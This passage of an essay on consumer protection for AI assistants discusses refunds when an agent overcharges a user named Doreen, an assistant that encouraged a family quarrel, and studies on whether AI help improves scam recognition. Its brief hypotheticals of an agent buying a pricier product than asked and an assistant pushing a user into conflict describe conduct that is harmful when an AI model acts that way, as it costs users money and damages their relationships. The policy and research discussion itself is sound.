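A refund rule modelled on the UK's would be easiest to apply to purchases an agent makes by itself. If Doreen asked for the cheapest suitable alarm and the agent bought one that cost $36 a year more, records of her request and the available prices would show the difference. The company could owe her a refund whether it had planned the overcharge or accidentally trained the agent to make it. This would give the company a reason to look for overcharges, much as refunds led UK payment firms to invest in stronger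 controls.

Refunds are harder to apply to advice, because Doreen might have bought the alarm anyway. A company that had to repay every customer who regretted following its advice might also stop giving any. A narrower rule could require repayment only when the company had hidden a commission, but it would still miss non-financial harm, such as a quarrel with her son that the assistant had encouraged.

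### Assistants that notice fraud

The knowledge that could help someone exploit Doreen could also help an assistant protect her. Suppose she asks how to pay a 15% tax on profits from an investment site. An assistant that saw only this question might explain bank transfers. One that remembered she had a new online friend and had never invested before could ask how she found the site and suggest she ask for the tax to be deducted from her balance. It could also offer to help her check the friend's photographs. A similar approach worked for some UK bank staff, who helped customers reach their own conclusions.

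Tan, See and Kok measured how much their predictions of a scammer's next message help people recognise scams. Thirty-six participants judged eight conversations unaided, while 42 others saw the predictions and a score for how likely a scam was. Accuracy was 89.6% without help and 95.2% with it, and the share of scams that people missed fell from about 12% to 3%. Nearly all the benefit came from fake job offers, which only 64% of people recognised unaided.

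Recognition of love and investment scams did not improve significantly, because at least 94% of people recognised them without help. These scores are weak evidence about real victims, since participants knew they were looking for scams and had no attachment to the person writing. Someone who has talked to a supposed fiancé every night for six months may ask an assistant for help with a visa letter without ever wondering whether he exists.

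Assistants also don't always give useful warnings to people who ask for them. When Tan, Igarashi and Echizen tested conversations that had a history, the unprotected agent gave protective advice in only 11 of 20 cases involving possible targets. A larger model would probably do better. The quality of such advice is also hard to measure. When two AI judges rated replies to 30 questions from users who seemed lonely, anxious or unsure of themselves, one rated 70% of the replies as protective and the other rated all of them as protective.

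These experiments tested help for people who were already looking for scams or worried about a relationship, so they don't show whether an assistant would notice a fraud while helping with another task, such as polishing a love letter. Researchers could test this by hiding signs of fraud in weeks of ordinary requests and including honest long-distance relationships for comparison. They would need to count false alarms as well as missed frauds, because Doreen may stop confiding in an assistant that keeps questioning her friends.

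Fraud protection also conflicts with limits on what the assistant remembers. If the assistant had deleted its notes about the new friend after a month, the question about tax would look harmless. A company could keep such notes for fraud warnings and prohibit using them for recommendations, but users would need an outside auditor to confirm that the company followed this rule.

The company's interests may also affect the warnings. A company that sells investments has good reason to warn Doreen about a fake trading site, but less reason to question its own expensive fund. She could ask another company's assistant for a second opinion, but then two companies would have details of her savings and worries.
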